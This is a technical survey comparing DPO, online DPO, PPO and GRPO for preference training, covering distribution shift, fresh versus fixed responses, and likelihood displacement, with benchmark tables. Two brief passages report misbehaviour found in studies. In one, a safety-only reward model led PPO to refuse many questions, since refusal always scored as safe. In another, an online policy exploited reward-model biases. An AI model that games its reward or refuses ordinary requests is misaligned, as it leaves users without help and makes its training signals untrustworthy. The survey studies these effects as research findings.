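Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to distribution shift. A model trained on Alpaca rarely writes responses like those in SafeRLHF, so the preference pairs give little information about the responses it does write. Further SFT on SafeRLHF reduces the mismatch, and DPO's safety rate rises by 16 points. Part of that rise may come from the SFT itself, since imitating safe responses teaches a model to be safe even without preference training. PPO, however, reached a safety rate of 99.5% without the extra SFT.

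Iterative DPO also reduces the mismatch, by training on fresh responses. The first responses came from the model that had received further SFT, and a learned reward model labelled the responses in every round. By the second round, 99.7% of responses were safe, but helpfulness stayed near −3, while PPO reached a helpfulness of 4.47 from the same SFT model.

None of these numbers measures drift. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the DPO model's unsafe answers were new or the same kind the SFT model had given. The SFT model gave unsafe answers more than half the time, so the DPO model's safety rate of 55.4% might mean that DPO changed the model too little, rather than that it made the model drift toward unseen responses.

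The reward model could fail too. When Xu and colleagues removed all pairs in which the two responses had the same safety label, PPO's helpfulness fell from 1.69 to −8.04, and the model often declined to answer. The reward model had learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and a refusal is always safe. The three-response example predicts this weakness in RLHF, because PPO optimises the learned reward even where the reward model has gaps. DPO's helpfulness fell much less.

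On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses, the differences were smaller. The average scores from an independent reward model were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, while human judges preferred PPO's on 45 and DPO's on 29. These margins are weak evidence on their own because there were so few prompts.

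Xu and colleagues also trained on only part of HH-RLHF to test the effect of narrower coverage. PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, so PPO kept 38% of its improvement over the SFT model and DPO kept about 14%. Song and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about how much coverage offline and online methods need.

### Programming

The most striking results come from competitive programming, where test cases show whether a program works. For each of the hard competition problems in CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and only 10 were run on the hidden tests after screening with the public ones. APPS has problems at three levels of difficulty, and the model had five attempts at each problem. The numbers below are for Code Llama 34B.

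| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

After one epoch of DPO on CodeContests, the model solved no problems, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO left the model worse than SFT on both CodeContests and APPS. PPO improved on SFT. On CodeContests, it also beat the previous record of 16.4%, set by AlphaCode, a larger system. But PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size, and with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it did slightly worse than SFT at all three levels of APPS.

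A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues, with Code Llama 13B on APPS, is more informative about the cause. They replaced the SFT model with the raw pretrained model, whose outputs are less like the training programs. DPO's pass rate fell from about 13% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. DPO thus depends much more than PPO on starting from a model that would plausibly have written the responses in its dataset.

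### Other explanations for the gap

Xu and colleagues put far more work into PPO than into DPO. With the 34B model, a plain version of PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, about half as many as iterative DPO. It reached 44.4% after they rescaled the advantages (how much better or worse each response did than expected), used a much larger batch, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. They ran PPO for up to 16 epochs on the programming tasks and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and values of β but only one learning rate, and they stopped after one epoch because performance was getting worse.

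Unequal tuning could account for a gap of several points. The 0% on CodeContests also depends on tuning. DPO started from an SFT model that scored 15.2%, so a low enough learning rate or an early enough stop would have preserved most of that score. The collapse shows that DPO can destroy an ability within one epoch at settings that worked elsewhere, but not that it is incapable of training a programming model.

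The source of the pairs also matters. For DPO on CodeContests, both the correct and the incorrect programs came from the dataset. Iterative DPO on APPS used the model's own programs, but the model often failed to write a correct one, and then Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response, so this training was still partly off-policy. Yan and colleagues tried the same mixture on mathematics problems with Baichuan2 13B. The share of answers with top marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when the model wrote both responses, but only to 32.9% when the chosen responses were dataset solutions and the rejected ones were the model's own failures. It fell to 26.8% when both responses came from elsewhere. The differences were much smaller for a 33-billion-parameter model. Mixed pairs could therefore explain why iterative DPO brought no improvement, but they did not cause a collapse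 in these tests.

Other work on code is consistent with this. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder got worse after DPO training on pairs that a different model had written. By contrast, *PLUM* (2024) used test cases to label a model's own programs, and DPO on these pairs raised one model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP from 76.8% to 79.6%. These benchmarks consist of short functions and are much easier than CodeContests, but the gain shows that DPO does not generally ruin programming ability.

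Code may also be unusually hard for the DPO loss, for a reason that has little to do with unseen responses. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) observes that a correct and an incorrect program are often almost identical. Most of the rejected program is then good code, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole program, including the correct tokens that follow the mistake. On this account, the loss still causes the problem, but better coverage would help only if there were enough data to reveal which tokens are wrong.

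Another difference is that on the programming tasks, PPO received its reward directly from the test cases, so it had no reward model to exploit. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites Xu and colleagues' results as an example of what RLHF can do with a perfect reward signal. In the paper's small experiments with GPT-2 Large, RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy had restricted capacity, but lost to it when the reward model was weak. Reward quality fits the programming results better than the safety results, for which PPO used an ordinary learned reward model. Even on APPS, it is an incomplete explanation, because iterative DPO trained on pairs labelled using the same test cases.

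In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a replication without perfect rewards. They trained Tülu 2 13B on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO had the higher average score on every dataset, but its mean lead across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points.

| Ability | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
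| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO led on all five datasets in coding, as Xu and colleagues' result would suggest, but the size of the effect was very different. DPO's worst coding score was 39.0, compared with 45.1 for the SFT model, which is a real loss but far from a collapse. PPO's lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset of conversations from the public website Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

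Yan and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO on writing Chinese poems and slogans to strict formal rules, and PPO did better on six of seven measures. Several groups have therefore found that PPO outperforms offline DPO, though usually by much less than on CodeContests. All of these comparisons, like the original experiments, used models from about 2023, so we can't tell from them how large the gap is for newer models.

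Xu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty on sampled responses keeps PPO from drifting, but their dialogue result is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the explanation is right, PPO should lose much of its advantage over DPO without the penalty. They tested this by setting β to zero. On the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.705 without the penalty and 0.718 with it, while DPO scored 0.611. On the programming benchmark APPS, the 13B model trained with PPO solved 13.0% of problems without the penalty and 15.1% with it, while DPO solved between 12.0% and 12.6%, depending on β. The penalty accounts for most of PPO's lead in programming but only about an eighth of it in dialogue.

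PPO's clipped updates also limit drift, even at β = 0. Any response the policy starts to favour soon appears among PPO's samples, and the reward model scores it. If the score is low, PPO makes the response less likely again. Offline DPO has no such correction, whatever loss function it uses.

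## The view that training on the model's own responses is what matters

On a third view, DPO's problems come from its fixed dataset, and its loss is sound. As the policy changes, offline training still compares responses the policy no longer produces, and the dataset has no labels for the new ones it does produce. The remedy on this view would therefore be to keep the loss and regularly replace the responses with new ones from the current policy.

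If this view is right, the same loss should produce a much better policy from fresh responses than from fixed ones. Online DPO should also do about as well as PPO or GRPO because all three train on responses from the current policy, even though online DPO computes no KL penalty from samples.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most detailed case for this view in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (May 2024). Earlier that year, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) had proposed online DPO, in which another language model judges the policy's new responses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that online DPO closed much of the gap between DPO and PPO, but not all of it.

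Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They also looked for exceptions and, according to Tang and colleagues' summary, found that online training brought no clear gain when the fixed dataset already contained responses like those the reward model scores highest.

### One loss and two sources of responses

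Tang and colleagues started from four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, then used it in place of human judgement to relabel every pair and, at the end, to compare the policies' responses.

Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model labelled one as preferred, and the policy trained on the labelled pair. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used IPO's squared loss instead of DPO's loss. They expected DPO to behave similarly because the two losses had given similar results in earlier work.

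It isn't obvious why the online policy should do better. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner collects new rewards from its environment, so it has information that an offline one lacks. Here, everything the online policy learned about preferences came from the same pairs that the offline policy trained on. The offline policy trained directly on the 11B model's labels for those pairs, while the online policy relied on a small preference model that had learned from them and made mistakes.

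Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts and plotted it against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. A policy can look better simply because it has moved further from the SFT model, so they compared policies at equal KL divergence.

Both kinds of training showed over-optimisation, with the win rate rising as the policy moved away from the SFT model and then falling. But the online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The difference in peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets.

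Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for offline training, but used only one configuration for online training. However, that configuration came from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarisation data, so the online policy also benefited from some tuning.

### What could explain the gap

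Online training might do better because its data has better coverage, since a changing policy writes far more varied text over thousands of steps than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run. Training a fresh copy of the SFT model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run step for step, and they confirmed that the resulting model is about as good. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. The shuffled dataset has exactly the same coverage, but training on it did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training.

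This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the runs use the same loss and the same pairs but differ in when the policy trains on each pair. In the original order, the policy trains on responses it has just generated. After shuffling, it might train at step 100 on a response it would not have generated until step 3,000, or train near the end on mistakes it stopped making long ago. The timing does not have to be exact, since the results held steady with a little shuffling and fell only as the shuffling increased.

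The original responses might also have been too poor to learn from. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final policies from the online runs, which had very high win rates, to generate both responses to every prompt. The 11B model labelled the pairs. Offline training on these much better responses improved the SFT model only slightly, and it still performed far worse than the policy that generated the data. The theory behind IPO predicts that the trained policy will beat the one that generated the data. But the theory assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset, and a strong policy generates only a narrow range of responses.

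Online training's advantage does not seem to come from using a more accurate preference model. A separate preference model ranked between 70% and 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies, ranking through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. If this accuracy were the cause, policies that rank pairs better should also write better responses, and they did not. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly, which is no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had almost no relation to win rate.

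Offline training had therefore taught the model to rank the pairs in the dataset, which is what its loss measures. But ranking these pairs correctly turned out to be only weakly linked to writing well, which is what developers want, so a falling loss on a fixed dataset is poor evidence that the model is improving.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between online and offline training comes from the type of loss. They replaced IPO, which like DPO is contrastive (it pushes the probability of one response up and that of another down), with a loss that imitates the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, and there was little difference on the third, Chatbot Arena.

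However, with a loss that only imitates, the shuffled replay did about as well as online training. Coverage was enough for that loss, while the contrastive loss also required the pairs to arrive at the right time. Tang and colleagues count this experiment as evidence against blaming the loss, but it could also support the loss's critics, because the loss is part of the problem if old pairs do their damage mainly when it pushes responses down.

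Finally, larger policies might not need fresh responses. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled replay narrowed considerably at these sizes. The gap between online training and training on the ordinary offline data narrowed more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would ever close. They had to train the larger models with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

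### Which change to the data helped

Tang and colleagues then looked for a fixed dataset that would work better. They paired responses from different stages of an online run, used the 11B model to label all the pairs, and trained offline on each set.

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset, close to what the SFT model writes | Among the best |
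| The SFT model and the online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Clearly worse |

Offline training improved when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, the model about to be trained. A large quality difference between the two responses did not help by itself, since pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 had one and still gave poor results.

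The original dataset did well because the SFT model had learned to imitate both responses in every pair, so the data were already close to on-policy when offline training began. But offline training on this dataset still lost to online training in the main experiment, so starting with near on-policy data helps but does not replace collecting new responses from the model as it trains.

Tang and colleagues used models that were small even for 2024, and they did not test their conclusions on the best models of the time. Their only judge was another model.

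### How fresh the responses have to be

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested the same question on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on 1,000 prompts from conversations with ChatGPT, with a reward model scoring the responses. The table labels the semi-online runs by how often the generating model was updated to match the policy. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses, and NuminaMath consists of held-out problems from the same source as the training problems.

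| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
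| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved the model on every benchmark, but in most cases by only about half as much as online DPO. Offline DPO gained less even though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written the offline responses itself and the same checker or reward model labelled both sets. People who consider DPO equivalent to RLHF would expect little difference under these conditions. The offline responses matched the model at the start of training but became less useful as it changed.

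On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. The Math500 scores were 58.9 and 58.7, with standard errors of more than a point, so the difference between them is not meaningful. With 64 prompts per step, the policy trained on about 6,400 prompts between updates to the model that generated its responses. This fits with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm. The responses need to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the current one.

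That tolerance is useful in practice because developers can keep the generating model fixed for many steps and produce all the responses for those steps in parallel while training continues. It also bears on the argument that PPO avoids drift because its samples expose bad responses as soon as the policy begins to favour them, since on these problems checking every 100 steps was soon enough.

How long updates can be delayed depends on the task. For chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable. The chat runs had so few prompts that 32 steps covered all of them, so training would have gone through the prompts about three times between updates.

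The second prediction of this view also held up. Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses, but on mathematics they came within a point of each other. On chat, online DPO led on AlpacaEval and GRPO led on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither changed the results much, and neither did an SFT retention term, which rewards keeping chosen responses likely. They suggest that the term made little difference because the chosen responses did not lose much probability in their runs.

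Xu and colleagues' programming experiments remain hard to reconcile with this view. Their iterative DPO performed far worse than PPO, but it refreshed its data much less often and trained partly on programs from the dataset.

#### Weaknesses in the comparison

The offline and online runs on mathematics also differed in their reference models. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generating model in online and semi-online DPO, but kept the original reference model throughout offline DPO. This could explain some of the gap on mathematics, because without the updates online DPO could collapse into very short responses and lower rewards. On chat, however, the gap was larger even though the reference model stayed fixed in every run.

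The chat results also have problems. A run of 1,500 steps goes through the 1,000 prompts about 47 times, which may especially hurt offline training because its responses are fixed, although Lanchantin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each run. The reward model also favoured longer responses, and the online policies' responses grew longer. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, but one comparison suggests that its scores exaggerate the improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model scored 62.8 after online training, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5. Training on 1,000 prompts is unlikely to have made the 8B model the better assistant in general. The gap between online and offline training also shrinks from 30 points to 23 when GPT-4o replaces the older GPT-4 judge.

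Training on responses newly sampled from the model did not protect abilities that the reward did not measure. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and math prompts avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

### When other models write better responses

Lanchantin and colleagues varied only the age of the responses, not whether the model in training wrote them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between the two in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Changing which model wrote the responses gives a less consistent result than changing their age.

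In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either the responses in UltraFeedback, which came from a range of other models, or new responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both kinds of response. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
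|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback in both rounds | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, and reached 44.5 after training on them in both rounds. Zephyr started much lower and gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own responses. After that first round, however, its own responses were much better training data. Phi-2 never gained much from either, and its win rates were too low for a difference of a point or two to be strong evidence.

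Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse examples in an early stage of preference training and good examples close to its own writing in a later stage. They report that further tests on Qwen 2.5 and Pythia models support this. The Zephyr result also makes sense, because when DPO uses a model's own responses, the preferred response can only be something the model already writes. If all of its responses are poor, even the best is a poor example. The claim that self-written data are better therefore applies only to models that are already reasonably good.

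### Results from 2026

*Apertus 1.5* compares offline and online DPO at two model sizes on dozens of benchmarks. The 8B comparison started from an intermediate version of the model, which averaged 51.4 on the benchmarks used during development. Offline DPO raised this average to 54.0, and online DPO raised it to 54.6. On a separate set of held-out benchmarks, the average was 49.3 before training, 50.8 with offline DPO and 52.0 with online DPO. Online DPO scored higher on both sets, but its lead was far smaller than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. On AlpacaEval, it scored well below offline DPO, at 38.6 against 49.9.

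Mixing the two kinds of data scored highest in this test, at 55.5 on the development benchmarks. Offline DPO followed by online DPO scored 55.4. When the developers repeated the comparison on their final SFT checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the mixture, and they chose online DPO for the released 8B model.

The 70B model gave a different result, this time starting from a checkpoint that had been through reinforcement learning.

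| | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all benchmarks | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Tool use | 43.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Mathematics | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |

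Offline DPO had the higher average, mainly because of its scores on chat and tool use. Reinforcement learning had made the model terse, and training on the offline data doubled the length of its responses, which probably explains part of the gain in chat. Online DPO did not lower the average in any of the categories shown, while offline DPO lowered it in knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

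Offline training kept up with online training on a large model here, but the comparison was unequal. The offline responses came from 24 other models with up to 675 billion parameters, and a judge model picked the best and worst response to each prompt. Almost all the chosen responses scored close to the maximum. Offline DPO therefore let the Apertus models learn from much stronger models, whereas with online DPO they could learn only from the best of their own responses. The online run on the 70B model also used a learning rate and β chosen for the 8B model. In an earlier test on a 70B model, the same settings had shortened responses and cut the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3, and a lower learning rate with a larger β avoided the damage. Better settings might have reversed the small difference in the averages.

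Because of a bug, some early 8B runs that the developers meant to be online used responses from the initial model throughout. These runs still improved the average by up to 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on the other models' responses. So the model's own responses were competitive with those of much stronger models even when never refreshed. The runs also differed in their loss and settings, so the 0.7-point difference is weak evidence.

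*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tested DPO on a narrower task, predicting protein structures, with a limited number of calls to a program that scores the model's predictions. With 100 calls, online and offline DPO did equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average score of 0.708 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The test used a single protein, but it shows one way the gap can depend on the number of calls. Online DPO could use the extra calls to score its improved predictions, whereas offline DPO gained little from them.

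*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO on a task that requires output in a strict format. At low values of β, the DPO model stopped following the format on unfamiliar inputs. The GRPO model followed it every time, even with no KL penalty, because any badly formatted response immediately received a negative reward. This fits the argument that training on the model's own samples limits drift.

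Strong models score too high on some benchmarks to measure a gap between DPO and online training. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model solved 94.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. On 30 harder competition problems, the starting model solved five, the DPO model four and the GRPO model six.

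Across different losses, online training had an advantage of 8.9 points in a comparison of 240 training runs.

### When online training does worse

Online training depends on whatever judges the new responses. If the judge is biased, the policy can learn to produce more responses that exploit the bias, which the judge then rewards again. An offline dataset uses the judge only once, on responses that weren't optimised to score well with it.

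*CroCo* (2026), which trains models on their own responses in several languages, reports one such case. Offline DPO improved the model by about 0.6 within 200 steps, and the model kept that gain. Online DPO, judged by the same external reward model, stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit features that the reward model overvalued. The online version may also have done worse because limited compute restricted it to 16 sampled responses per prompt.

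*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model to label data for a stronger one, Qwen2.5-3B. The method consistently worked better offline than online. The weak model had learned to judge responses like those in the offline dataset, and the stronger model's new responses were too different from them. Tang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their small preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data. Online training still did better in their experiments, so it can keep its advantage even when the judge loses some accuracy.

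Online training can also become unstable when the reward is complicated. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to interpret search queries, with a reward that combined several goals. Offline DPO raised the reward from 0.836 to 0.843, and a version that chose its pairs by comparing rewards within a group of responses raised it to 0.861. GRPO showed signs of instability under the same reward, although it did better on the search component. The paper attributes the stability of offline training to its fixed and varied pool of responses, and suggests that the same pool may limit how good the model can become.

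More generally, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can destabilise training and cause a large drop in performance. Lanchantin and colleagues' collapsed runs fit this description. Online DPO's best results are better in most comparisons, but it needs a trustworthy judge and more carefully chosen settings. A developer who has neither may do better with a good fixed dataset.

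### Closing the gap without new responses

Two groups report matching the results of online training with methods that use only a fixed dataset. If they are right, fresh responses are not the only thing that matters.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) reproduced the gap on Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes, even though its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs. They accept that training on the policy's own responses explains part of the gap, but they attribute much of it to the separate reward model, which judged new responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit rewards did.

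Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model without generating new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains it on the fixed pairs and uses it to estimate the probability that each chosen response beats the rejected one. DPO then trains on a blend of these probabilities and the original labels, so a narrow win counts less than a clear one. They report results comparable to those of iterative DPO with about 42% less training time.

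This partly conflicts with Tang and colleagues, who found that a policy's accuracy in ranking pairs is only weakly related to how well it writes. But they did not test whether a separate model's probabilities make better labels for a fixed dataset. DP3O may work because soft labels stop the loss from pushing margins toward infinity, as it does with single labels. If so, DP3O would be more a repair to the loss than a substitute for fresh responses.

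*Humanline* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on instruction following was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after online training as after offline training on other models' responses. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh then changed the offline method by regularly updating the reference model to a recent version of the policy and by clipping each token's probability ratio, much as PPO does. With these changes, the gap disappeared even though the offline data was the same.

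Their result holds only if the reference model assigns fairly high probability to the offline responses at the start of training, and they do not claim that the method works on every dataset. Responses with high probability under the model are close to ones it could have written itself. So a better loss may let a policy keep learning from old responses, but those responses still have to be similar to the model's own.

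## Where probability goes when preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen responses often become less likely even though the loss pushes their probability up. If DPO is equivalent to RLHF, this should be a side effect of moving toward a better policy, and the lost probability should go to responses that are at least as good. If the loss itself is the problem, some of that probability should go to bad responses that appear in no preference pair. If the problem depends on the source of the training responses, the harm should come mainly from pairs that another model wrote.

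### Near-identical pairs

Several groups reported in early 2024 that DPO can make preferred responses less likely. That February, Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive and showed in controlled settings that this can happen when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few edits. In mathematics, for example, a wrong solution may differ from the right one by a single digit.

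The tokens before the changed digit have no effect on training, because they have the same probability in both responses and cancel out of the margin. After the digit, the two responses contain the same tokens. DPO pushes the probability of these tokens up after the right digit and down after the wrong one. The network processes the two contexts in almost the same way, so the pushes partly cancel. But the push on a token is stronger when the token is less likely. If the wrong digit makes these tokens less likely, the downward push is stronger, and their probability can fall in the correct response too.

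Yuan and colleagues (2025) described the general condition, which they call gradient entanglement, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recounts. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the network's parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

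$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) \propto \langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2$$

The chosen response becomes less likely if the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients is larger than the squared length of its own gradient. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −1 and that of the rejected one by −4. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows by 3 and the loss falls.

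### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement, which they measure by the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

It is usually impossible to list every response that gained probability, so the experiment used a case where it is easy. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. The table gives averages over ten such runs, each with a different prompt.

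| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token, start → low point | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
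| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, displacement was harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped outputting "Yes" in the exact form it was trained on, but the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. When the tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability could move to the opposite answer. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

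These experiments show that several possible causes aren't necessary. They used one prompt and one token per response, so the cause can't be conflict between training examples or interaction between the tokens of a long response. An 8-billion-parameter model also has plenty of capacity to learn one preference. The same thing happened without the initial SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### Why "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

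A language model's last layer works with two kinds of vector. The network turns the text so far into a hidden embedding $h$, and every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a single pair of tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_c} - W_{y_r}$, so the score of every other token $z$ changes in proportion to

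$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_c} - W_{y_r}\rangle$$

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the first coordinate represents negative meaning and the second represents how common the word is as a one-word reply.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vector | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 2) |
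| Change in score after one step | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Probability before | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| Probability after | 45% | 0.01% | 55% |

"No" and "Never" are equally negative, so the difference between their unembedding vectors, (0, 2), contains no information about negation. The training step shifts the model toward common one-word replies, which helps "Yes" more than "No". The margin between "No" and "Never" still grows. In a real model, the unembedding vectors also change, which helps the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

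For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a further source of displacement from the hidden embeddings. They simplified it into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_r|} h_{x,\,y_{r,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}} \Big\|^2$$

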